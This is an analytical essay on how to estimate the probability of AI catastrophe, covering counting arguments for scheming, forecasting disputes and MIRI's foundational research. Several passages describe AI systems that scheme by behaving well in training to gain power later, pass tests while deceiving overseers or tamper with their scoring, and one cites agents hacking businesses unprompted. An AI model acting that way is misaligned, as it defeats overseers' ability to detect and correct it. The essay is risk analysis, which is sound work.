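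Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. That figure is reliable only if the report's argument is sound, and the argument could rest on a bad theory, a bad model or a calculation error. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is. The overall chance of disaster is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

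The same rule applies to arguments for danger. Let C be a catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Either the argument is sound or it isn't, so there are two ways for a catastrophe to happen, and their probabilities add up:

P(C) = P(C and A) + P(C and not A)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Writing "|" for "given", this becomes:

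P(C) = P(C|A) × P(A) + P(C|not A) × P(not A)

Here a sound argument is one whose reasoning and assumptions hold up, so that a person who knew this would adopt its figure. Suppose someone would put the probability of catastrophe at 20% if the argument for danger is sound and 2% if it is not, and has 70% confidence in the argument. Their estimate should be:

20% × 0.7 + 2% × 0.3 = 14.6%

They then read Müller and Cannon, and Grace, and their confidence falls to 30%:

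20% × 0.3 + 2% × 0.7 = 7.4%

The estimate has roughly halved. But if someone would put the probability at 20% even without the argument, their estimate stays at 20% however little they trust the argument. The table shows the estimate for three different probabilities without the argument, always assuming 20% if the argument is sound.

| Background estimate | 70% confidence in the argument | 30% confidence | No confidence |
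|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14.6% | 7.4% | 2% |
| 10% | 17% | 13% | 10% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The risk estimate falls by the loss of confidence multiplied by the gap between the two conditional estimates. In the first row, confidence drops by 0.4 and the gap is 18 percentage points, so the estimate falls by 7.2 points.

Ord and colleagues note that doubt about an argument can lower extremely high estimates as well as raise extremely low ones. Suppose an argument would make catastrophe 99% likely if it were sound. Someone who is 80% confident in the argument, and would otherwise put the risk at 10%, should have an overall estimate of about 81%. To stay near 99%, they would have to be almost certain of the argument or have other strong reasons to expect a catastrophe.

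The rule also applies to the charge about pre-paradigmatic fields. Someone who treats the argument for danger as a typical product of a field that will discard 80% of its work might give it 20% confidence. With the figures from the first row, their estimate of catastrophe risk would be 5.6%.

Only new doubts should change an estimate. Someone who already allowed for the vagueness of "goal-directed" when they estimated the risk at 30% shouldn't lower the estimate again each time another critic mentions it.

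Researchers may also repair a flawed argument. An earlier accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a gap in its safety argument. The argument relied partly on the Earth having survived so far, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Their corrected argument put the risk below one in a trillion per year, compared with the earlier limit of two in a billion. The repair strengthened the original conclusion, and repairing an argument for danger could do the same.

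### Where the background estimate could come from

The hardest number to choose is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is unsound. Ord and colleagues said the same about the Large Hadron Collider, and thought few people would claim to know that probability.

How much a failed argument for danger should lower the risk estimate depends partly on how it fails. Suppose a friend warns that a local bridge is about to collapse, but he had read a report about another bridge with the same name. His warning is no longer evidence, so the bridge seems as safe or unsafe as it did before he spoke. If an inspector had instead found the bridge unusually strong, there would be a reason to think it safer than before.

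A vague term in the argument for danger removes support for a high estimate of catastrophe risk, so the estimate returns to the background figure. If Müller and Cannon are right that very intelligent systems would reconsider harmful goals, that is evidence against danger and could take the estimate below the background figure.

Other arguments for danger can keep the background estimate well above zero. Physicists gave several arguments that the Large Hadron Collider was safe, so that if one failed, others would still support their conclusion. They argued that any black holes it made would quickly evaporate, and that even if they didn't, cosmic rays would have created similar black holes in dense stars, which astronomers can see have survived. With AI, Nielsen's warning about the misuse of obedient systems doesn't depend on what "misaligned" or "goal-directed" means. Separate arguments help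 only to the extent that they don't share a weakness, so two arguments that both rely on "goal-directed" might fail together.

People can also compare AI with other things, but the comparisons conflict. Humanity has survived every technology so far, including Cowen's examples of fire and the printing press, which suggests a low estimate of the risk. That record is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Tegmark and Bostrom noted, nobody would be around to record a failure. Grace points out that corporations are powerful, pursue goals that don't fully match human goals, and have not destroyed humanity. On the other hand, people now have far more control over the world than chimpanzees do, which suggests a higher estimate. Grace doubts that intelligence alone explains differences of this kind, noting that elephants don't rule over gnats.

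A person who sets aside the argument for danger can't simply adopt Häggström's 10% as a background estimate, because he reached it partly by accepting that argument. Many answers in surveys of researchers also depend partly on it. A background estimate has to come from people who would give the same figure without the argument.

A critic who calls the argument for danger hopelessly vague may be justified in giving up a higher estimate of the risk, but still needs separate reasons for putting it at 1%.

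## When the probability of catastrophe is itself ill-defined

Someone who stops trusting the argument for danger is supposed to fall back on a background estimate of the risk. Some critics deny that anyone has good grounds for such an estimate. In their view, the question "how likely is a catastrophe?" has no determinate answer.

People still offer single figures. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10% (L.A. Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". If nobody knows how to make the estimate, it is unclear why 10% would be more reasonable than 1% or 40%.

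### Bertrand's paradox

Some probability questions have no answer until someone adds information. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published an example in 1889. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners touching the circle. Someone then draws a chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, at random. Bertrand asked how likely the chord is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

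*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), a post on LessWrong, goes through three ways to choose the chord:

- Pick two points on the circle and join them. Turn the triangle so that one corner sits on one of the points. The corners divide the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side only if the other point lies on the far arc. The probability is 1/3.
- Pick a line from the centre to the edge, pick a point on it, and draw the chord through that point at a right angle to the line. The chord is longer than a side if the point is in the inner half of the line. The probability is 1/2.
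- Pick a point anywhere inside the circle and draw the chord that has this point as its middle. The chord is longer than a side if the point falls in an inner circle with half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

None of these calculations contains a mistake. Each uses the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour any. But the principle doesn't determine whether the possibilities are pairs of ends, points on a line or points in a circle. In Hadamard's terms, the question fails the condition of uniqueness. It becomes well-posed once someone specifies how the chord is drawn. For example, if a person spins a pointer twice to mark the two ends, the answer is 1/3.

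### The counting argument

A common argument for expecting AI systems to have bad goals depends on a similar idea of choosing a goal at random. The argument is that a trained system could end up with any of a vast number of goals, very few of which are good for people, so it will probably have a bad one.

As it stands, this argument ignores training. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, compares it to arguing that nobody can build a car because most arrangements of car parts aren't cars. His more careful version considers only systems that do well in training, and it concerns "scheming", which means performing well in training as a way to gain power later.

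Suppose developers reward a system for collecting gold coins. A system that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to do well, such as getting coins or getting the reward itself. A schemer could want as many paperclips as possible, or staples, or happiness. Any of these goals would give it a reason to collect coins during training, if doing so helped it gain power afterwards. So most of the possible systems that do well are schemers, and training will probably produce one.

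The final step needs a way of counting goals. Suppose someone recognises three kinds: the one the developers intended, reward for its own sake, and a goal that leads to scheming. With equal weights, the probability of scheming is one third. If they then split the scheming kind into 98 varieties, such as paperclips and staples, there are 100 possibilities, and equal weights make the probability of scheming 98%.

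| How the goals are divided | Possibilities | Probability of scheming |
|---|---|---|
| The system schemes or it doesn't | 2 | 50% |
| Intended goal, reward, scheming | 3 | 33% |
| The same three, with scheming split into 98 varieties | 100 | 98% |
| The same three, with the intended goal split into 98 varieties | 100 | 1% |

Splitting the intended goal is no more artificial than splitting the unintended one. A helpful system might follow the letter or the spirit of its instructions, for example, and might or might not ask when in doubt. Depending on how the goals are split, the probability ranges from 1% to 98%, without any new evidence about AI.

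Carlsmith noted that the space of possible goals isn't well defined and seems infinite, so the argument needs a measure, a rule for how much weight each group of goals gets. He compared the problem to guessing where someone went for dinner. Even if there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, the person might simply prefer Mexican food, so it is tempting to spread the probability over cuisines instead of restaurants.

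Carlsmith therefore relies on a "hazy" counting argument. He reasons that there seem to be many ways for a system to become a schemer and still do well in training, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone explains why training would avoid it. He admits the argument is "unprincipled and informal". Partly on this basis, he put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a system that is somewhat better than human, pursues goals, understands its situation and has gone through standard training.

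### The objection from networks that generalise

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) points out that the same reasoning predicts that AI systems will hardly ever work. It describes a neural network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples, out of 100 million possible sums. The number of ways to answer all the sums while getting those 992 right has more than 430 million digits, and nearly all of these ways get most of the other sums wrong. Counting therefore suggests that the network will fail on new sums, but such networks do learn to add.

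Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can represent the bad solutions. When the researchers rewarded networks for failing on new data, they found networks that were almost perfect on the training examples but no better than chance on other data. Many were close to the good networks that ordinary training finds. Ordinary training therefore misses the bad ones for some reason other than their rarity.

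Belrose and Pope also reject the principle of indifference. They argue that the principle works for dice because people make dice to be fair. Some philosophers would keep the principle but apply it only to whatever is most basic in explaining an outcome. Belrose and Pope reply that goals are not basic in this way. On their view, a system learns many habits suited to different situations, and "goal" is a word people use to summarise the resulting behaviour.

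In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Alex Turner, then a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, agreed that such counting arguments provide "~0 evidence" that standard training will produce schemers. He called himself an expert on irrelevant counting arguments because he had written two papers that used them. He mainly objected that they count the wrong thing. Training adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and some behaviours result from far more settings of those numbers than others. A sound argument would have to estimate what share of the possible settings leads to scheming.

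### What the defenders reply

Hubinger accepted that counting behaviours is invalid but said he had always counted parameter settings, or weighted goals by their simplicity. Simple behaviours correspond to more settings, so this kind of count correctly predicts that networks learn to add, and the addition example refutes only the crudest counting argument. But Turner notes that Hubinger also agrees that nobody understands the space of settings well enough to do the count.

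Carlsmith replied differently, arguing that before anyone had trained large networks, it would have been reasonable to give substantial weight to the possibility that they would fail on new data. Experience then showed otherwise, but experience with one question needn't settle another. Suppose Bob's town has a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses. Knowing that he played golf last week would help us little in guessing whether he ate at one of the town's thousand Chinese restaurants or one of its hundred Mexican ones.

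Carlsmith also thinks people need something like indifference. If one of a town's 1,000 residents committed a murder and there are no clues, it seems right to think that any particular resident probably didn't do it. But residents are separate people who can each be counted once, whereas goals have no such natural units.

A commenter on the 2026 LessWrong post tried to avoid choosing units by arguing that almost any way of weighting goals gives friendly ones a tiny share, unless someone deliberately builds in a preference for them. The post's author replied that this is "a counting argument about counting arguments". The commenter's argument assumes that people can count ways of weighting goals, even though they couldn't agree on how to count the goals themselves.

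The objections defeat the claim that scheming is nearly certain because many different goals would lead to it. Carlsmith's weaker claim partly survives. The number of such goals is a reason not to dismiss scheming, but it doesn't determine whether the probability should be 25%, 5% or 60%.

### What knowledge of training would have to supply

In principle, facts about training could replace the count. If developers trained 1,000 systems in the same way and could reliably tell that 30 of them scheme, the probability that the next one schemes would be about 3%, whether people divide goals into 3 kinds or 100. Nobody can reliably detect scheming, since a schemer would try to pass every test. Researchers therefore need other ways to learn what training favours, including experiments on the goals that simpler systems acquire.

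Knowing which goals training favours matters far more than knowing how many goals there are. Carlsmith imagines 2<sup>100</sup> scheming goals for every non-scheming goal. If one step of training can halve the set of remaining goals, an advantage worth 100 steps would cancel that ratio, and a very large training run may have more than a million steps. The advantage could favour either side, because schemers have to do extra reasoning about when to behave well, which may reduce their performance, but they can have simpler goals, which training may favour.

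The LessWrong post illustrates the point with animals. Of the possible sets of DNA that would produce something at least as clever as a mouse, hardly any would produce legs. Yet evolution has made legs common among clever animals, because legs are useful. The post adds that nobody knows how hard it is to set up a training process that makes "don't kill us" similarly common.

Belrose and Pope end by putting the probability that scheming will arise spontaneously at "perhaps 0.1% or less". Refuting the counting argument can't supply that figure, because it removes a reason to expect scheming without showing that scheming is unlikely. They also mention evidence about training, for instance that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with the long chains of reasoning that scheming requires. Evidence of this kind could support a low estimate, but this example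 has become weaker since 2024, because newer models can write out long chains of reasoning before they act.

A person can reject the counting argument entirely and still have other reasons to expect a catastrophe. Turner said in 2024 that he was not arguing that alignment is easy, and he still worried about misuse and about people giving AI agents large projects. By October 2026, he put the chance of human extinction or a catastrophic derailment of civilisation at roughly one in three, according to NDTV Profit's *Sounding the Alarm* (2026), and he called the figure intuitive, not the output of a formal model. NDTV's *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years* gives the period as ten years and quotes his condition: "It depends on what we do next." The reasons he gave NDTV in *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026) concerned what AI agents had done, such as hacking into real businesses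 without being told to.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on unreliable probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) extend the criticism from one argument to every estimate of the risk. They say a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic, and that all three fail for extinction by AI.

The most familiar way to estimate a probability is to use past cases. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, but there are no records of anything similar to extinction by AI. Forecasters can also rely on a theory, as they do for asteroid impacts, but no comparable theory covers technological progress and the decisions of governments.

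That leaves personal judgement, which a forecaster can defend by pointing to a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor show why such a record would be little help even if skill carried over between subjects. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability, and a second who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. A judge would need about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better.

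A 2022 tournament illustrates the disagreement. AI experts and people with excellent forecasting records spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the probability of AI causing human extinction before 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while the skilled forecasters' median was 0.38%.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on these probability estimates. They recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development because they think such restrictions would probably increase the risk. In *AI as normal technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they declined to put probabilities on their own predictions and called on governments to make reducing uncertainty a major goal.

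Narayanan and Kapoor republished the 2024 essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. In a new preface, they write that current estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024. They don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone. Narayanan advises a panel that forecasts AI progress, and both favour numerical forecasts on most subjects. But they want policymakers to understand that estimates of existential risk, unlike most forecasts, don't come from a validated method.

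The philosopher Carissa Véliz draws a similar lesson in *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (The Irish Times, 2026). She compares a forecast of 30.5% with one of 0.38% and says that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". Some of the gap arises because the higher figure is for the death of most of humanity by 2200, while the lower one is for extinction by the end of this century. Véliz also thinks the lower forecasts are probably closer to the truth, but that is hard to know if we are clueless.

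### Replies in defence of probabilities

Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor say the risk may be "negligible", a word that readers will interpret very differently. Numbers also let people track how views change. In the two months before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, commentators contradicted one another, while the combined forecast on Metaculus rose from 34% to 70%.

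Hickman then imagines two people, one who puts the risk from AI at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. They agree that they would worry more if a cyberattack used AI to shut down the US power grid for a day. The first gives such an attack a 1% chance and says it would raise their estimate to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching a one-in-a-thousand risk implies a total risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the person's estimate. The error helps her case in a way, since nobody could have found it if the person had only said "very unlikely".

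The Ukraine example is less useful for judging extinction forecasts, because everyone knew within months whether the invasion had happened. Hickman's reply shows that numbers are useful for stating and comparing beliefs, but not that those beliefs are well supported, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny.

Aryeh Englander, a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, objected that the uncertainty applies to their own claims too. If nobody can estimate the risk, the two of them can't be confident that restricting AI development would increase it. And if a policy should do some good when the risk is negligible, it should also do some good when the risk is high.

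Narayanan and Kapoor list reasons why forecasters may exaggerate the risk of catastrophe, but set aside reasons why forecasters may underestimate it, on the grounds that people who want to restrict others' freedom have to justify doing so. That may be a good rule for governments, but it isn't evidence about the size of the risk, so adopting it is no reason to lower an estimate.

### A range in place of a single figure

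If the probability of catastrophe has no determinate value, no particular estimate is justified, whether high or low. Someone who said 90% because nearly all goals are bad has to give up that figure, and so does someone who said 0.1% because nothing like this has ever happened. Neither can return to a background estimate, because that is also in doubt.

It doesn't follow that every number is equally good. Suppose a reader accepts Carlsmith's other credences from 2021 but thinks that nobody can say, within a range of 5% to 95%, how likely alignment is to be difficult in his sense. If the other four credences that lead to disempowerment stay as they were, the result is:

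65% × 80% × (5% to 95%) × 65% × 40% ≈ 0.7% to 12.8%

The reader can't defend 5.4% any more, but can still reject 50%. If the other credences are also in doubt, the range becomes wider.

Bets show what such a range means. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if a civilisation much like ours, elsewhere, suffers an AI catastrophe. A person whose estimate is exactly 10% should buy the ticket for anything less than $10 and sell it for anything more. Someone whose range is 1% to 50% would buy it for less than $1, sell it for more than $50, and do neither at prices in between. When a commenter on the LessWrong post argues that willingness to bet always reveals a probability, the post's author describes something like this attitude.

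The middle of the range has no special status. The arithmetic mean of 1% and 50% is 25.5%, but the geometric mean is about 7%, and choosing either just because it is in the middle repeats Bertrand's problem. Someone with reasons to think some values likelier than others can give more information than a range. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates prefers to show the whole spread of values, because an average can mislead when the inputs are very uncertain. If there is an even chance that the true risk is 0.1% or 20%, the average is about 10%, which is the right figure for a single bet but is far from both possible values.

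A range of probabilities can be enough to make a decision. Suppose the risk is somewhere between 1% and 50%, and a safety measure would remove a tenth of it. The measure would lower the risk by between 0.1 and 5 percentage points. If a reduction of 0.1 points justifies its cost, it is worth adopting anywhere in the range. If its cost is justified only by a reduction of at least one point, it is worth adopting only when the risk is at least 10%, so the range isn't enough to decide. Someone using a single estimate would reject this more expensive measure at 7% and adopt it at 20%, without seeing how much the decision depended on the number chosen.

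### When the range may be narrowed

Agreeing on the question is sometimes enough to narrow the range of estimates. Turner's one in three includes a derailed civilisation, whereas Hubinger's figure is for extinction alone. A person's estimate for the next ten years should also be lower than their estimate for the next hundred.

New evidence usually moves both ends of the range. If it doubles the odds of catastrophe, 1% becomes about 2% and 50% becomes about 67%, so the range widens in percentage points. The range narrows when the evidence counts against the assumptions behind one end. Suppose the 1% depends on schemers being very rare and the 50% depends on most advanced systems being schemers. If researchers could examine many advanced systems and found that one in ten was a schemer, both ends would have to move inwards.

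Checking forecasts of smaller disasters, as Ord and colleagues suggested, might help too. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters predict harms from the loss of a billion pounds to the death of a tenth of the world's population. Its forecasters put the chance of AI killing about a billion people by 2050 at below 5%. But the blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, warns that a trend in deaths caused by AI would describe today's technology, not the future systems that people worry about. Good forecasts of small disasters narrow the range of estimates for large ones only if there is reason to think that both have similar causes.

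Agreement among forecasters is weaker evidence than it looks. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that later forecasters might start from the published medians of the 2022 tournament and adjust them only slightly. Their estimates would then be closer together even if nobody had learned anything new about AI.

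## When failure to state the problem makes success less likely

Someone who can justify only a range of probabilities for catastrophe can still ask whether a fact should raise or lower that range. Researchers who would raise it point out that nobody can state the alignment task, and they expect companies to build very capable AI anyway.

Dog breeders produced fast dogs long before anyone understood genetics, by racing the dogs and repeatedly breeding from the winners. It is harder to breed a dog that will never bite a child, because no test as quick as timing a race can show that a dog is safe. A dog that has bitten nobody may not yet have met a child it would bite.

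### Why capability could arrive first

Nate Soares (2018) made this argument when he explained why MIRI had turned to "deconfusion", its name for learning to think about a topic without talking nonsense. He expected smarter-than-human AI to be enormously powerful at optimisation, roughly the search for whatever best meets some standard. The greater that power, the more precisely people need to aim it. But he admitted that, if pressed to explain "optimization" or "aiming", he would have to be careful not to talk nonsense himself.

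One of Soares's examples was a chess program, which nobody expects to take over the world, however fast its computer is, because it reasons only about the board. Some alignment difficulties seem to begin only when a system reasons about the real world, but Soares could not say exactly what that means. Reasoning about the real world can't require a correct grasp of physics, since ancient people reasoned well without one. It might mean having a small model of all of reality, but then it is unclear why a hunter-gatherer's idea of a forest full of spirits should count when a chessboard doesn't. Soares thought even these questions were probably confused. He concluded that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle" and that nobody could yet name this one.

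People can build capable AI without precise concepts. Evolution produced human minds through many small improvements, without a theory of intelligence. Companies could likewise reach very capable AI by adjusting systems until they do well on tests. Soares also used evolution to illustrate the danger. It favoured people who passed on their genes, but people came to want things that merely tended to go along with that, and today they eat ice cream and use birth control.

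Evolution is better evidence for the claim about capability than for the claim about goals. A single case is enough to show that a process without understanding can produce intelligence, but not how often such a process produces the wrong goals. AI developers can also watch for bad goals and try to correct them, which nobody did during human evolution.

In a 2022 post about other researchers' plans, Soares had an imaginary opponent raise this objection. He replied that the corrections he had considered all looked likely to fail, because a system's abilities may begin to grow from sources other than training, just as most of what people know today comes from books and culture rather than their genes. Even if training had improved the system's goals along with its skills, its skills might then improve without its goals improving too. Soares said he was summarising his views in the post, not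 fully arguing for them.

### The test of unlimited computing power

MIRI looked for the parts of the task that nobody understands by asking what researchers still could not solve if the problem were far simpler. In *MIRI's Approach* (2015), Soares imagined a programmer with a computer the size of Jupiter and the single goal of filling the universe with as much diamond as possible.

Unlimited computing power would be enough to solve some difficult AI tasks. One such task is to answer questions from an indestructible box that shows a picture, asks about it and scores the answers. A program could consider every explanation of the box's behaviour up to some length, discard those that don't fit what it has seen, and favour the simplest of the rest when predicting which answers will score well. The program would be hopelessly slow on a real computer, but researchers know how to write it. The box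 has to be indestructible because the program seeks only a high score, and it might otherwise get one by breaking the box open and changing the scoring.

Nobody knows how to write the diamond program, even though diamond can be defined exactly as carbon atoms, each bonded to four other carbon atoms. The program has to model the world, predict the results of different plans and choose the plan that leads to the most diamond. To do this, it must find the carbon atoms in its own model. The brute-force method can't help, because its explanations only predict what the program will observe and have no labelled parts to inspect. The program would also have to keep recognising diamond if a scientific discovery led it to model the material as protons, neutrons and electrons instead of atoms.

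This difficulty doesn't depend on disagreement about values, since people can agree completely on what diamond is and still not know how to make a machine pursue it. In his 2022 post, Soares wrote that we still had "basically no idea" how to build a diamond maximiser. Training might produce a system that makes diamond-like things in many situations, but he expected the system to start pursuing something else once it became far more capable.

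Soares compared the state of alignment with the early history of computer chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe wrote about the Mechanical Turk, a machine that supposedly played chess. He correctly concluded that it was a hoax, but part of his argument was that no machine could play chess. He wrote that each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, while no chess move has to follow from the last. In 1950, Claude Shannon explained how a computer could play perfect chess by working through every possible sequence of moves. No computer could finish that search, and Deep Blue relied on many shortcuts when it beat the world champion almost half a century later. Soares thought that someone who knew only as much as Poe would not have been ready to work on the shortcuts.

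Some readers of the 2015 essay doubted that the test finds the right problems. Jacob Cannell suggested that assuming unlimited computing power might make a problem look harder than it is. A system that could model the distant future in detail would need a goal that covered everything in that model, whereas children start with a small picture of the world and develop their values as it grows. Another commenter argued that the puzzle about carbon atoms assumes a system with one true model of the world. A real system would have to switch between several models, and researchers would have to match up the concepts in them to build any useful general AI. If so, ordinary AI research might solve the problem without special effort on safety.

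Soares replied that messy methods sometimes give way to a better theory. Programmers in the 1970s built "expert systems" from large collections of handwritten rules. They could have decided that nothing tidier was possible, but Judea Pearl and others then developed a theory of reasoning with probabilities that replaced many of those rules. Cannell answered that the theory had displaced expert systems in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks were now replacing them almost everywhere.

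In the same exchange, Soares imagined asking a programmer from the future how to make a machine model the world at many levels. He expected the programmer to explain a method. He asked whether Cannell instead expected to hear that nobody knew how it worked, because it was just a big neural network that had trained for a long time. Developers of today's language models would have to give something close to the second answer. Their success supports Soares's 2018 point that AI can become capable without the conceptual advances MIRI was looking for, but it doesn't show whether safety requires them.

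### How MIRI lost confidence in finding a statement in time

MIRI made foundational research of this kind its main focus in 2013, according to its history. In 2018, Soares still thought it "very possible" that researchers would clear up enough of the confusion before anyone built human-level AI. In April 2022, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve alignment. He presented the post as an April Fools' joke (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*), but his later writing is just as pessimistic.

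In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that a textbook from the future would probably be enough to solve alignment, but he doubted that people would work out its contents in time. According to a footnote quoted by a reader of MIRI's 2024 strategy update, he and Soares both believed that people shouldn't attempt technical alignment at their current level of intelligence and should first find ways to make themselves smarter.

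In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people will lose control of superhuman AI by default, according to AI Frontiers (2025). Their chapter on AI companies' alignment plans is titled "An Alchemy, Not a Science" (online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 11*). In another supplement, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they write that solving alignment seems to require a much better understanding of intelligence, on which scientists have made little progress in seventy years.

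They also explain why companies can't just ask AI to solve the problem. An AI system able to solve it would be clever enough to deceive people, and people who don't understand the problem couldn't tell a correct solution from a mistake or a trap. MIRI (2026) stated in May that catastrophe was the most likely outcome if anyone built superhuman AI with present methods, and it pointed to widespread calls for an international ban.

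MIRI's growing pessimism is evidence that a precise statement of the alignment problem is hard to find, since its researchers spent years looking for one. But MIRI had only three researchers in 2015, and in 2018 it decided to keep most of its results private, so outsiders can't easily judge how close it came. Its failure to find a statement also isn't evidence that AI safety requires one.

### The three conditions

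The lack of a precise statement makes failure much more likely only if three conditions hold:

1. AI capability keeps advancing without the statement.
2. Safety requires the statement.
3. People can't correct early failures.

If capability stopped advancing, researchers would have time to work out how to state the problem. If safety didn't require stating it, they could succeed without doing so. And if they could correct early failures, they might learn what they needed from their mistakes.

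The progress of deep learning is strong evidence that capability can advance without a statement of the problem. Governments could still stop that progress, as MIRI now wants them to. It might also slow if further advances turned out to need the same missing ideas as safety does.

In 2018, Soares considered how a theory of alignment might affect capability. He gave the example of interval arithmetic, in which a computer returns a lower and an upper limit for each answer. This shows users how large the error could be, but doesn't speed up the calculation. A theory of alignment might similarly make AI safer without making it more capable. Or it might be more like probability theory, which helped researchers invent modern machine learning. If so, finding a statement of the alignment problem could also shorten the time available for using it. MIRI kept its research private partly for this reason.

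Yudkowsky (2026) defends the third condition in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. His first example is Viking 1, a NASA spacecraft that landed on Mars in 1976. Its engineers couldn't visit it to make repairs, so they designed it to receive software updates by radio. In 1982, an update meant to protect its battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. This broke the radio link the engineers relied on to correct mistakes, and they never regained contact.

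Many researchers expect to learn from smaller AI failures before a fatal one is possible. Yudkowsky replies that people can learn a great deal and still not learn enough. NASA had experience from earlier probes, knew the relevant physics and could test equipment on the ground, but still lost the Mars Observer in 1993, three days before the probe was due to enter orbit. The likely cause was fuel vapour that leaked slowly through a valve during the eleven-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted, under conditions that nobody had reproduced exactly on Earth.

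Yudkowsky denies that he wants a perfect mathematical theory before anyone tries anything. So the third condition can hold even if the second doesn't, because a project may allow only one attempt and still succeed through careful engineering. Understanding doesn't guarantee success either. He points out that Soviet engineers had a written theory of why the Chernobyl reactor wouldn't explode.

His examples show that recovery plans can fail, but he chose them because the plans failed, so they don't show how often that happens. Viking 1 had worked on Mars for six years by then, and it had landed safely on its first and only attempt. How far the comparison applies to AI depends largely on how much the first systems able to take over would differ from the systems people had already tested.

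### Whether safety requires a statement

Steam engines worked long before there was a theory to explain them. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712. Sadi Carnot published his analysis of the limits of heat engines in 1824, and physicists worked out the laws of thermodynamics around the middle of the century. In the meantime, engineers had made engines far more efficient. They had also made them safer, partly because boiler explosions were obvious and other engineers survived to improve the design.

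Deep learning also advanced with little theory to explain it, although Cannell thought Soares underrated the theory that did exist. Researchers could measure whether a network recognised more images than the last one, and a poor network usually did little harm. Experiments can replace theory when they give clear feedback, as Aaronson argued about science in general.

Cryptography shows what can happen when the feedback is poor. In 1979, Adi Shamir, Ronald Rivest and Leonard Adleman designed a way to play poker without cards, for example over the telephone. The players turned each card into a number and encrypted it, so that nobody could read an opponent's hand. Richard Lipton then found that the encryption left one mathematical property of each number unchanged, so a player could learn something about a card from its encrypted form.

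The designers had made it hard to recover a card, but a fair game also requires that players learn nothing else about it. In 1982, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali precisely defined encryption that hides all such partial information, and designed a scheme that met the definition. Before then, someone could have tested the poker system for years and seen every game run normally. Even so, attackers later learned secrets from things that such definitions left out, like how long a computer took to decrypt a message.

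Safety is more likely to require a precise statement of the problem if failures are hard to see and something is searching for gaps in the design. People do this searching in cryptography, but an AI system may do it itself, even without any wish to deceive.

Soares described an experiment by Bird and Layzell (2002), who used a simple computer search to design a circuit that would produce a regular signal. One design worked by turning part of the circuit board into a radio receiver and amplifying a signal from a nearby computer. If they had tested the design only in a simulation that left out radio, they wouldn't have seen what could go wrong.

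Cannell proposed making AI safe by trial and error, much as engineers improved steam engines. Researchers would begin with about a hundred childlike AI systems, test how kindly they behaved, and keep the safest designs as the systems became more intelligent. This could work if the tests expose unsafe systems while they are still weak. If unsafe systems learn to behave well only during tests, the problem is more like cryptography, where passing tests doesn't show that a system is secure.

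Neither history settles whether alignment needs a precise problem statement. Someone who expects visible, gradual failures might put the probability that it does at 10%, while someone who expects hidden failures might put it at 90%.

### How foundational research is supposed to help

MIRI's supporters disagree about how a theory of intelligence would make AI safer. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) distinguishes four arguments for research on such a theory.

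| Argument | What the research would provide | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some useful knowledge, for example about flawed ways of making decisions | The same knowledge might make AI more capable and leave less time for safety work |
| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts that help people notice and fix safety problems | Research on existing AI systems might clear up the same confusion |
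| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one safe advanced system | Good reasoning may be too messy for an exact theory |
| Prediction | A theory exact enough to predict roughly how any AI system will act | The same as for precise specification |

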